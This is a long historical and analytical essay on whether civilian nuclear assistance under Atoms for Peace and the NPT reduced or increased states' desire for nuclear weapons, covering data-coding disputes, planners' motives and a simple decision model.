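# Whether sharing civilian nuclear benefits reduced or increased states' desire for weapons

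## What was shared, and how a wish for the bomb is measured

Civilian nuclear assistance is the government-approved transfer of nuclear technology, material or know-how for peaceful use. The United States began to offer it widely after December 8, 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower gave his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations General Assembly. The Soviet Union, Canada, France, West Germany and other suppliers followed. Recipients got reactors, fuel and training, and promised not to use them for weapons. One hope behind the offer was that states that already had the peaceful benefits would want the bomb less.

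Scholars still dispute whether sharing civilian nuclear technology made states less interested in weapons. The skills and materials that run a reactor also help to build a weapon, so the same shipment could reduce a government's interest in the bomb and also help it build one sooner. Researchers can't observe that interest directly. They can observe whether a state began a weapons program, but often only decades later, and they disagree even about that. The question has come up again because some proposals for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level) would offer states a similar trade, in which they get access to the benefits of AI in return for giving up their own AGI programs.

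### Reactors, fuel and the two routes to bomb material

A national nuclear program usually starts with physicists, chemists and engineers who train abroad and then work at home on a research reactor, a small reactor used for teaching, experiments and making isotopes for medicine and industry. Many countries stop there. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists Denmark, Greece, Jamaica and Portugal among the states that had research reactors but never went on to produce nuclear electricity.

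A power reactor is far larger and needs a steady supply of fuel, which most countries buy from abroad. The most common type, the light water reactor, uses ordinary water as its coolant. Miller counted thirty-one countries with working nuclear energy programs and twelve that made fuel rods for light water reactors.

Civilian nuclear technology overlaps with weapons mainly at two steps of the fuel cycle, one before the reactor and one after it. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Light water reactors need roughly 3 to 5 percent, which enrichment plants now produce mostly with gas centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers prefer. By the time uranium reaches reactor grade, most of the separation work for weapon grade is already done.

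In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Reprocessing dissolves the intensely radioactive used fuel in a chemical plant and separates out the plutonium. A civilian operator may want to reuse the plutonium as fuel or reduce the waste it has to store, but the plutonium can also be used for the core of a bomb. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are better sources of plutonium for weapons, though Miller notes that light water reactors also produce usable plutonium. Neither enrichment nor reprocessing makes much economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so a request for either tends to alarm other governments. Help with these two technologies, with weapons material or with bomb design is called sensitive assistance.

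The overlap is limited. Running a power station does not teach a state how to shape explosive charges around a plutonium core. A state can also build a bomb without a power station. Israel, North Korea and Syria all tried to do so using secret facilities, with no public energy program. Miller cites the physicist Scott Kemp's view that a country with modest technical skill can build centrifuges on its own and hide them fairly easily.

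### The terms of the offer

Eisenhower asked the countries that produced nuclear materials to give some of them to a new international agency. According to the commentary in Milestone Documents, the agency was to guard this stock and use it for medicine, farming and "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". The stock stayed small, and most help came instead through nuclear cooperation agreements, which are treaties or contracts between two governments. The United States told an international conference on the planned agency that it had already negotiated such agreements with 39 nations, according to a statement archived by the human-rights group ICAAD.

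The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Its statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not further any military purpose. The agency could provide materials, equipment and training. A member that wanted help with a project had to promise not to use it for any military end and had to accept inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion, known as safeguards. The safeguards covered only that project, so a government could lawfully run an uninspected plant alongside an inspected reactor.

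The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, closed that gap for its members. Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them, or to seek help making them. Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and forbids all parties to export such material, or equipment for processing it, without safeguards. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, provided the state keeps its promise under Article II, and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing, but Miller thinks it can cover both, and quotes critics who call it a "giant loophole" because a state can assemble most of what it needs for fissile material while remaining a member in good standing.

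All of these terms govern conduct, so a government could comply with them and still want a bomb as much as ever. Some planners expected that a state with the benefits would also stop wanting one, but no text made that a condition.

### Demand, capacity and the decision to start

Much of the argument about Atoms for Peace fails to separate three things: demand, capacity and the decision to start a weapons program. Demand is how much a state's leaders want nuclear weapons, for security, prestige or domestic reasons, however difficult or expensive they are to get. Capacity is the skills, material and facilities that make a weapon cheaper or quicker to build. The decision to start a program depends on both, and on the political penalties other states can impose. Japan has had ample capacity for decades but no weapons program since 1945, while Libya sought a weapon for years with very little capacity.

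Capacity is easier to observe than desire, and much of it has nothing to do with reactors. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, score each country from zero to seven, with one point each for uranium deposits, metallurgists, chemical engineers, nuclear engineers, electronics and explosives specialists, nitric acid production, and electricity production. An industrializing country earns several of these points without help from a nuclear supplier.

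In a 1983 passage that Miller quotes, the physicist John Holdren warned that nuclear energy programs could be an "irresistible temptation" to a state that would not have been provoked enough to start a weapons program from scratch. In his account, the capacity a state gains from its energy program makes a bomb easier to build, so the same provocation could lead it to build one without any increase in its demand for weapons.

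Sagan (2010), in a chapter on nuclear latency (a state's ability to build a weapon it has not built), complains that sorting causes into "supply-side" and "demand-side" has drawn attention away from how each affects the other. A reactor program, for instance, creates institutions whose leaders have their own wishes. Nor do people within a state always agree on whether they want weapons. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, finds that some Brazilian officers favored an eventual weapons program but never gained significant political support. The navy, which won control of the nuclear program, argued against weapons and for submarine propulsion.

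### Coding a wish from conduct

Leaders who want a bomb have good reasons to deny it, and their records stay classified for decades. Even governments with intelligence agencies have often misjudged other countries' intentions. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 percent of those that can be checked against the historical record were correct, but the assessments from the late 1950s, when the first wave of civilian agreements was under way, were highly inaccurate.

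Researchers therefore classify what states did. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a widely used dataset with three stages. Exploration means a state "seriously considered building nuclear weapons", even if it never took major steps. Pursuit requires important steps toward a weapon, such as a political decision by cabinet-level officials, movement toward weaponization, or developing technology that has no other use. Acquisition means having a weapon. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one states that at least explored the option, seventeen that launched programs and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, though another published summary of the paper gives sixteen programs.

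Jo and Gartzke instead date a program from the year in which a country's highest decision maker authorized it. For states that never declared a program, where nobody can find such an order, they use the year in which nuclear activities "are seen to increase noticeably". Those activities include buying or building reactors, except small research reactors.

This fallback makes it hard to tell what civilian assistance did. Jo and Gartzke date Iran's weapons program from 1974, citing the atomic energy organization it set up and the ten-year fuel contract it signed with the United States that year. They date Iraq's from 1973, when it opened talks to buy French reactors. In such cases the assistance is itself part of the evidence for the program, so some correlation between the two is built in. The data can also miss demand when a state lacked the capacity to act on it. Jo and Gartzke grant that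 Egypt had nuclear ambitions in the late 1950s and 1960s, but they record no program because it failed to obtain the large reactors it would have needed for plutonium.

Christopher Way's updated version of the Singh and Way data, which Miller uses, lists Egypt, Australia, Libya and Syria as having pursued a weapon. Jo and Gartzke include none of these four, but they do include Sweden, Romania and Yugoslavia, which Way treats as having only explored the option. The two standard sources therefore disagree about whether seven countries had a program at all.

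### Argentina

Argentina may be the most doubtful case, although both sources record a weapons program there. The country founded its atomic energy commission in 1950, started a research reactor of American design in 1958 and opened a German-designed power station, Atucha I, in 1974. It refused to join the NPT, insisted on a right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, and secretly began an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978. Jo and Gartzke date the weapons program from 1976 to 1990.

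In *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (1999), Julio Carasales, a retired Argentine ambassador, denies that Argentina sought nuclear weapons. He writes that it aimed to master the whole fuel cycle so that no foreign supplier could hold it back. Argentina accepted safeguards on everything built with foreign help but refused them on what it built alone, partly out of national pride and partly as a bargaining tool. Its negotiators would tell reluctant suppliers that if they didn't sell the technology with inspections attached, Argentina would develop it without any. Hurtado, in *Semi-periphery and capital-intensive advanced technologies*, goes further and argues that US policy used the fear of proliferation to protect a market shared among a few exporters.

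Carasales does admit that had Brazil built a weapon, or even set off a "peaceful" explosion, Argentina "would have no option but to do the same". He thinks this unspoken assumption helps to explain why Argentina resisted binding commitments. That is close to what specialists call hedging, in which a state keeps the ability to build a weapon quickly without deciding to build one.

Aaron Karp, a security scholar, answered Carasales in an exchange of letters, *Argentina and the Bomb* (2000). Karp conceded that no decree ever authorized a bomb. He pointed instead to the navy's leadership of the nuclear program, the drive for a complete fuel cycle, and the air force's attachment to a ballistic missile, the Condor-2, that made little sense without a nuclear warhead. He argued that powerful groups kept the option open and acquired technology as it became available, and that a shortage of money and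 foreign technology slowed them. Karp also asked whether proliferation is an either/or matter or one of degree, and objected that anyone who demanded absolute proof would have cleared India until two months before its 1998 tests. Carasales replied that Karp would let states impose severe sanctions on the basis of suspicion and rumor.

Karp's concession affects the coding because, if no leader authorized a weapon, Argentina fails the main test in Jo and Gartzke's codebook and qualifies only under the fallback test of visible activity. US intelligence was no surer at the time, expressing "great uncertainty" about Argentina's intentions in an estimate written after the 1982 Falklands war and now in the UMD Digital Archive. In July 1984, after an elected government had taken office, it concluded in another estimate from that archive that, on the discernible evidence, Argentina had no program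 to develop or test nuclear explosives. Jo and Gartzke code the program as continuing for six more years because, they argue, President Raúl Alfonsín curbed the activities without ending them. The hedging account seems to me to fit the record best, but it doesn't clearly belong in any of the three stages.

Argentina's case is small, but it changes the totals. Using Way's coding, Miller finds seventeen states that pursued nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. Five of them had an energy program first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running when pursuit began. Without Argentina, there are sixteen states, four with an earlier energy program and none with a running power reactor. Pakistan falls outside the last group because its first power reactor started up in December 1972, eleven months after its weapons program began. Jo and Gartzke's coding would put India in that group,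 because it has India stopping its weapons program in 1965 and restarting in 1972, when the Tarapur power station had been running for about three years.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers seldom test their findings against alternative codings, even though the start and end dates of programs are ambiguous. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a handful of changes can reverse a result because there are so few cases. Researchers can also come to treat published codings as fact. For example, researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, called Singh and Way's categories the "truth" when they tested a model of proliferation against them.

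### Why more programs need not mean more demand

Even a perfect list of weapons programs would not show whether states' desire for the bomb had changed. Suppose that five governments value a bomb at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a common scale, and that the burden of a program, in money, time and political trouble, is 7. Two of them start programs. If foreign assistance then trains their engineers and supplies a reactor, and the burden drops to 5, three start programs, though no government wants the bomb more than before.

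The number of governments that start programs can rise even if sharing reduces their desire for the bomb, as was originally hoped. If assistance lowers the values slightly, to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but also cuts the cost of a program to 4, three governments start programs, one more than without sharing. The count can also mislead by falling when desire hasn't changed. If assistance brings inspectors and a supplier who can cut off the fuel, the cost may rise to 9. At the original values, only one government then starts a program, though the one that dropped out wants the bomb as much as before.

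## What the planners of Atoms for Peace and the NPT expected

The officials who planned nuclear sharing worried from the start that it would give countries the capacity to build weapons. They wrote at length about bomb material, Soviet propaganda and the cost of reactors. There is little sign in their papers of the idea that a country with reactors would want the bomb less. The closest they came was to suggest that such a country would have more to lose by diverting its fuel.

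### The warning of 1946

In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, later the first head of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), finished a plan for international control of atomic energy. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they wrote that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If governments merely promised not to make bombs, only good faith would stop them from turning a peaceful program into a military one.

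The Acheson-Lilienthal Report predicted that this would make rival governments want the bomb more. It said that suspicion of a neighbor's intentions, and the fear that followed, were "strong incentives" for a government to begin secret work. It did not expect inspectors to solve the problem. A single gaseous diffusion plant, an early type of enrichment plant, might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters.

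They proposed an international authority that would do the dangerous work itself and leave the rest to nations. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, lists small research reactors and "denatured" fuel (altered to be useless in a bomb) as safe. The next slide puts nuclear power plants under the heading "on 2nd thought, not so safe".

The plan included civilian benefits mainly to help the agency recruit better staff, rather than to satisfy the states that received them. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued in a later chapter, also in Atomic Archive's copy, that an agency with only police work to offer would attract the kind of man who had once joined the prohibition squads. An agency that also developed power, medicine and research could recruit better people, and its inspections would improve.

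A much-quoted finding from 1946 is that weapons need "the same industry" by which people raise their standard of living. In the original, this helps to explain why no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, since industrial skill was spreading everywhere. Miller cites it as a warning about nuclear energy, but the warning about civilian atomic energy comes later, in the "interchangeable" passage.

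Bernard Baruch took a tougher version of the plan to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In August the United States made its whole nuclear program secret and effectively banned nuclear exports, as the political scientist Peter Lavoy recounts in the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

### The 1953 speech and the Soviet objection

Eisenhower abandoned both secrecy and international ownership. National governments would run their own reactors under inspection, an arrangement close to the one the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had judged unworkable in 1946.

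The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* lists four objectives that Eisenhower gave for the new agency in his speech of December 8, 1953. It should encourage research into peaceful uses, begin to reduce the destructive power of existing stockpiles, show that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than about armaments, and open a new channel for talks. He also hoped to hasten the day when fear of the atom would begin to disappear from the minds of people and governments in East and West. That is the closest he came to a claim about states' desire for weapons, and it concerned the Cold War blocs more than the countries that would receive reactors. He expected the knowledge behind the weapons to reach other countries, "possibly all others", and didn't argue that power stations would make them want weapons less.

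According to the State Department history drafted in about 1956, Eisenhower's speech countered a successful Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons, expressed a "genuine humanitarian desire", and offered a way to draw material out of weapons stocks. The history notes that he did not explicitly mention safeguards.

Twenty days after the speech, Robert Bowie, who ran the department's policy planning staff, wrote in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953) that research and medicine would need too little material to matter much, but that common use of power reactors would leave "substantial amounts of fissionable material" in many parts of the world. He thought the cost of reactors would limit the danger, and that their design might make the material hard to remove and convert. He added that a state whose economy depended on atomic electricity would be less able to divert material on a large scale.

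That last remark is an argument from dependence. Bowie didn't explain his reasoning, but presumably a government that took nuclear material from its power stations to make bombs would lose the electricity. That prospect might discourage it from building a bomb, but wouldn't make it want one less. The remark also applies only to large-scale diversion, whereas a first bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium.

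The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, raised the same danger in a memorandum he handed to the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in Geneva on April 27, 1954. The Soviet government argued that producing electricity from atomic energy on an industrial scale also produced weapon material, so promoting peaceful uses would increase the world's supply of it. Moscow made this argument partly because it wanted governments to accept an unconditional ban on the use of nuclear weapons before they negotiated about anything else. When *Pravda* publicly rejected Eisenhower's plan a month later, its article closely followed the memorandum, according to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*.

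The physics behind the objection was still correct. In its replies in May and July, the United States argued that governments could devise ways to guard against diversion from power reactors, that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material, and that countries with the knowledge had an obligation to share it. It also denied that the plan was an arms control measure. That fits poorly with Eisenhower's second objective, and *Negotiating Verification*, a history of safeguards diplomacy, classes his pool of material as an arms control proposal. By late November the Soviet government had agreed in principle to a joint study of diversion. *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, an account of technical talks on control, describes ideas such as a radioactive tracer, uranium-232, to help inspectors follow enriched fuel, and a limit of 5 percent enrichment for most power reactors.

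Some American advisers doubted that controlling the fuel would be enough. In October 1955, Farley passed on the draft findings of Harold Knapp, an AEC analyst, in *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy*. Knapp thought the main threat from Atoms for Peace would come from power reactors and plutonium separation abroad rather than from the material the United States supplied. He thought any reasonably industrial country could learn from published work how to build a plant that separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for about half a million dollars. A reactor to feed it would cost $10 million to $15 million. Knapp named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina among the countries where a weapons capability was not a remote prospect.

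A month earlier the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main advisory committee, had gone further. He told a State Department adviser that without effective international controls even India, once it had some plutonium, "would go into the weapons business". Lavoy quotes the remark as evidence that officials generally understood the risk. Rabi was also predicting how recipients would behave, and his prediction contradicted the hope that reactors would satisfy them.

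### What officials wanted from the program

Publicity is the best documented motive. The minutes of the National Security Council (1955) for February 10 record a long argument about a draft policy on atomic power abroad. Dulles told the council that giving up the program would be "altogether disastrous" for foreign policy, and he feared the consequences if the American offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff". Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, said that the speech had transformed attitudes there and that such efforts could attract young leaders from all over the world. Opponents raised cost, security and the difficulty of working with foreign scientists. Nobody in the discussion of atomic power suggested that a country with a reactor would lose interest in weapons.

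The historian John Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, calls the program a "polyvalent propaganda exercise". He quotes Eisenhower's aides, who proposed donating an amount of material that the United States could spare and the Soviet Union would struggle to match. Krige presents the speech announcing the program as an answer to the outcry over the Bravo hydrogen bomb test, which he dates to March 1953. The test took place in March 1954, after the speech, so it can help explain why officials persisted with the program but not why Eisenhower announced it. Krige's argument about intelligence is stronger. A classified appendix to a 1950 State Department report had already recommended scientific exchange as a way to learn what other countries were doing, and the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy gave American scientists a chance to do that.

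There was also a commercial motive, but later export sales can make it look stronger than it was in the early 1950s. American firms were reluctant to invest in nuclear power at all. Krige describes how the AEC, lacking a good economic argument, appealed to Cold War rivalry to bring them in. At the February meeting Robert Cutler, who presented the draft, warned that most power reactors the United States built abroad would need an American subsidy. Eisenhower replied that reactors might still prove economical in the countries of the Andes. When the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, kept worrying about cost, Eisenhower added that people in Paris were paying $62 a ton for coal, so atomic power might already make sense in some places.

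NSC 5507/2, the policy that Eisenhower approved in March 1955, combined several of these motives. The United States was to keep its lead in peaceful atomic energy, develop it quickly in friendly countries, strengthen the cohesion of the "free world", forestall the Soviet Union, secure foreign uranium and other source materials, and prevent diversion to weapons. When the State Department and AEC (1957) reviewed progress, they began with American leadership and free-world cohesion. They thought the program's most significant achievement might be a wider awareness that peaceful uses needed international control. They also asked for a thorough revision of the policy because many of its provisions were out of date, and NSC 5725/1 replaced NSC 5507/2 later that year.

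Safeguards were therefore a stated aim, and officials also made them a condition of assistance. Recipients of American reactors or fissile material "ordinarily" had to send used fuel to American plants for reprocessing, which would have kept them from obtaining the separated plutonium. They also had to accept accounting and inspection. Lavoy finds that Washington didn't enforce these rules very strictly, and that other suppliers asked for less. Buyers also resisted the rules. In May 1955 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic program, turned down a standard research reactor and asked for a power reactor without the essential safeguards, which he called "onerous". American officials would consider a sale only with inspections.

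There is less evidence that the planners sought leverage by making recipients dependent. Bowie's remark, the rule on used fuel and the interest in foreign uranium all suggest this motive, but none of them amounts to a plan. Historians have since given the motive more weight. Jacob Darwin Hamblin, in *The Wretched Atom* (2021), argues that the United States used the promise of peaceful technology to gain influence over poorer countries and their resources. Mara Drogan, in *The Nuclear Imperative* (2016), traces how officials worked out a policy on exporting power reactors after the speech had already raised expectations. That sequence fits Dulles's worry in February 1955 that speeches had got ahead of performance, and it makes it less likely that the planners had a settled design in 1953.

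Officials certainly wanted to satisfy recipients and win their goodwill, but in some places they thought demand for reactors was too low and tried to increase it. In late 1955 the American government put on an exhibition in New Delhi with a reactor diagram thirty feet high, and nearly two million people came. Lavoy accuses the planners of "wishful thinking", but he means their hope that Washington could control what other countries did with the technology. Some of them may have privately believed that governments would come to want reactors instead of bombs, but they didn't base policy on that belief.

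### Who asked for Article IV

In the 1960s the recipients of civilian nuclear aid began to set terms of their own. The first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT, from August and September 1965, dealt mainly with the transfer and acquisition of weapons and contained no article on a right to peaceful nuclear energy. That November the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and states without the bomb began to say what they wanted in return for promising not to acquire it.

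West Germany had no seat on the committee that negotiated the treaty in Geneva, so it lobbied Washington and sent the committee's members a memorandum in April 1967. It feared that the treaty would hold back civilian industry, that inspectors would carry off commercial secrets, and that the nuclear powers would keep a technological lead. Japan and Italy had similar worries. All three were industrial countries that already had reactors or were building them, and they wanted protection against commercial loss. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to address their concerns by offering to open American civilian plants to IAEA inspection, so that the burden would not fall on these countries' firms alone.

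The matching drafts that the two superpowers presented on August 24, 1967, included an Article IV that recognized a right to develop nuclear energy and to take part in exchanges of information, but obliged nobody to help. In September Mexico proposed requiring parties to give assistance if they were able. The superpowers accepted a softer commitment to cooperate in January 1968, and after a debate in the General Assembly that spring they added equipment and materials to the exchange, along with a reference to the needs of developing areas. Mexico's argument was much closer to a bargain, because it treated help with nuclear energy as something the nuclear powers owed to states that renounced weapons.

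Brazil and India also wanted to keep the right to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The treaty denied them that right because such a device would be indistinguishable from a bomb, and neither country signed.

Lavoy calls the NPT "a refined, negotiated expression of Atoms for Peace". This fits the inspections and the general exchange of technology for promises, but pressure from the states without weapons did much to produce the entitlement in Article IV. Those states also didn't assume in their arguments that reactors would remove the desire for a bomb. A government that asks for something in return for giving up an option still values the option, and West Germany was defending an industry it intended to have whether or not it signed.

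Officials' expectations are a poor guide to the reactors' actual effects. At the February 1955 meeting, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, listed the sale of heavy water to India among the program's achievements. The water was for the Cirus reactor, which later made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. Lavoy writes that American officials never suspected that Bhabha was trying to produce weapons, but Rabi had named India as a risk within months of the sale. Civilian help could just as easily have weakened another government's interest in the bomb without anyone in Washington planning it, and the council's minutes would not show whether it did.

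## How a civilian offer could lower or raise demand for weapons

An offer of reactors and fuel could discourage a government from building a bomb in two ways. The government might get the electricity and prestige it wanted without a weapon (satisfaction), or it might come to rely on foreign fuel and equipment that it would lose if other states caught it building one (dependence). The offer could also encourage a government to build a bomb in three ways. Trained people and working facilities make a weapon cheaper to build, a new nuclear agency may lobby for one, and a civilian program gives the government an innocent explanation for buying sensitive technology.

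Only satisfaction matches the original hope behind the offer. Whether it can work depends on why a government wanted the bomb.

### Three reasons to want a bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sorts the explanations into three models. In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to counter foreign threats, especially nuclear ones, unless they can rely on an ally's weapons. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers or politicians promote a weapons program because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and foreign threats mainly give them an opportunity to promote it. In the norms model, a government builds the bomb, or refuses to, because of what the choice shows about the country's modernity and identity.

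Under the security model, a reactor is a poor substitute for a bomb because it can't deter an invasion. A government that fears a nuclear-armed neighbor should want the bomb as much after the reactor opens as before. On this logic, Sagan explains, the NPT matters because it reassures states about each other. Each would like to be the only nuclear power in its region but will hold back if its neighbors do. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Hal Brands finds a similar point in the work he reviews on superpower cooperation, which is that states restrain themselves partly because they expect the great powers to restrain their rivals. The inspections that come with civilian aid could therefore reduce demand in a neighboring country, even if the reactor doesn't reduce it at home.

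The idea that civilian nuclear technology could satisfy a state's desire for weapons is most plausible under the norms model. Leaders who want to show that their country is modern might do it with a power station, but a bomb may bring more prestige. Sagan reports that a poll after India's 1974 nuclear test found that 91 percent of literate adults had heard of the explosion, and 90 percent of those said they were personally proud of it. India had been running the Tarapur power station for about five years by then, and the public still took pride in a further nuclear achievement.

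Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, compares several countries and concludes that domestic politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both. If that is right, a civilian offer can satisfy only states that face no serious threat, and those are the states least likely to build a bomb anyway. Sagan's view allows such an offer to work more widely, because he thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly.

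### Satisfaction and dependence

If civilian nuclear benefits satisfy a government, it should lose interest in weapons even when it could build them unnoticed and its supplier couldn't punish it. This effect would be hard to detect, because many of the states that accepted the civilian offer most readily had little interest in weapons to begin with. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, names Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco as countries that were at peace with their neighbors and quick to ratify the NPT, which opened the way to American fuel for research reactors. Verdier thinks countries like these would probably have given up the weapons option for much less. Counting them as successes for nuclear sharing would wrongly attribute their existing lack of demand to the reactors.

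Dependence on foreign nuclear supply, which Bowie had hinted at in 1953, only increases what a state stands to lose if it is caught seeking weapons. Miller quotes a 1974 American government study that listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign nuclear programs. The planners of the early 1950s wrote nothing that explicit. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, adopted the same condition in 1992. Bell (2023) counts American strength in the civilian nuclear industry among the reasons Washington could change other governments' incentives, though Miller notes that the American position in that market has weakened considerably.

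South Korea's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of civilian nuclear benefits. When South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for a reactor then under construction. By Verdier's account, the United States also promised to keep its military presence in the country. South Korea gave up the plant, but either the threat to its electricity supply or the promise about its security might have been enough to persuade it.

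Dependence on foreign suppliers should restrain a state less once it can make its own fuel, find a more lenient supplier or hide its weapons work. If civilian benefits have satisfied the state, its lack of interest in weapons should persist in all three cases. A state that gains its own enrichment plant and still shows no interest in a bomb is therefore better evidence for satisfaction than a state that imports all its fuel.

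Dependence can also create opponents of the bomb inside the government. Miller cites an argument by Sagan and another scholar, Steven Miller, that people who run successful nuclear power companies want to keep their access to foreign technology and capital, so they tend to cooperate with nonproliferation rules.

### Cost, advocates and cover

Lower cost, the pressure behind Holdren's "irresistible temptation", should lead more states to start programs and more to finish them, with demand unchanged.

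New advocates, by contrast, can increase demand itself. According to Sagan, the groups that most often push for weapons are the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces and certain politicians. In his account, scientists in state laboratories favor a project because it is technically exciting and keeps money coming in. They find sponsors in the military, and the coalition then wins over politicians by playing up foreign threats and shaping how politicians see the costs. Sagan concedes that nobody has a well-developed theory of when such coalitions win. And if a government sets up an atomic agency because it already wants a bomb, the agency's lobbying is a result of demand as well as a cause.

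The third pressure is the political cover that comes from having a peaceful reason to own dangerous technology. Miller argues that cover should help states acquire weapons but shouldn't make them more likely to start a weapons program. That seems too sharp a distinction, because a leader who expects a power program to disguise purchases of enrichment equipment has a better chance of success, and so should be more willing to start.

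Civilian cover can also help end a weapons program. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a government caught working on weapons can back down more easily if it can claim the work was peaceful all along, because it avoids public humiliation.

A civilian program also makes weapons work easier to notice. Miller points out that regular foreign purchases give intelligence agencies chances to learn about the program, that reactors and their scientists are obvious targets for surveillance, and that inspectors visit most facilities. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology and said it was for energy. The United States objected every time and at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards.

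Secret programs have sometimes been harder to detect. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries knowing. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq and judged that the country would need a large foreign reactor to get a weapon by the 1990s. Miller thinks American officials underestimated the program partly because of this assumption. American intelligence noticed a new North Korean reactor in 1982, two years after construction began, but didn't realize until 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium.

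### A rule for the decision to start

A simple rule puts these pressures on one scale. A government starts a weapons program if

**pV − C − q(S + B) > 0**

Here p is the chance that the program succeeds, V is the weapon's value to the government, and C is the program's cost. Other states detect the program with probability q. If they do, the government suffers sanctions worth S and loses civilian benefits worth B.

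Political scientists use similar conditions. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) study a state that might arm and a rival that might try to stop it. In their appendix, if there is no deal, the state invests in arms only if the cost is less than the chance of success multiplied by the gain, discounted because the gain comes later. The rule above leaves out the discount and adds a penalty for detection.

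Satisfaction is the only one of the five mechanisms that lowers V. Dependence raises B. Cheaper know-how lowers C and raises p. Advocates persuade leaders that V is higher, or that C is lower than it really is. Cover lowers q or S, while inspectors and foreign spies raise q.

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real state.

| Situation | p | V | C | q | S | B | Result |
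|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No civilian aid | 0.4 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | −15 |
| Aid, weak detection, little dependence | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | +15 |
| Aid, strong detection, heavy dependence | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | 0.9 | 10 | 40 | −20 |

Without aid, the expected value of the weapon is 0.4 × 100, or 40. This is less than the program's cost of 50 plus the expected penalty of 5, so the government does not start the program. Aid makes the program cheaper and more likely to succeed, and the government starts it if detection stays weak. If the same aid brings good detection and benefits worth 40 that the government could lose, the government again decides against the program, by a wider margin than without aid. V is 100 in every case, so satisfaction does not explain this restraint.

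Satisfaction alone would have to be fairly strong to remove the government's reason to start. With weak detection and little dependence, V would have to drop from 100 to 75. Inspections alone wouldn't be enough. If B stays at 10, even certain detection leaves the result at +5, because the government has too little to lose.

The rule also assumes that the supplier would cut off the benefits. Suppose the government in the last row thinks the chance of a cutoff is only one in four. Its expected loss of benefits after detection falls from 40 to 10, the result becomes +7, and it goes ahead with the program despite the inspectors. A supplier that wants to protect an export industry or keep an ally may find it hard to convince anyone that it would stop shipments.

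### When an offer can buy restraint

A supplier can also offer civilian nuclear aid in exchange for a promise not to build weapons, and the government then has to compare the deal with the bomb. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models this as open-ended bargaining between a state that could build weapons and a rival that would lose from it. If the rival would credibly attack to prevent a bomb, or if a bomb costs too much, the state doesn't build and gets nothing for its restraint. Otherwise, the rival makes concessions at once and the state accepts them.

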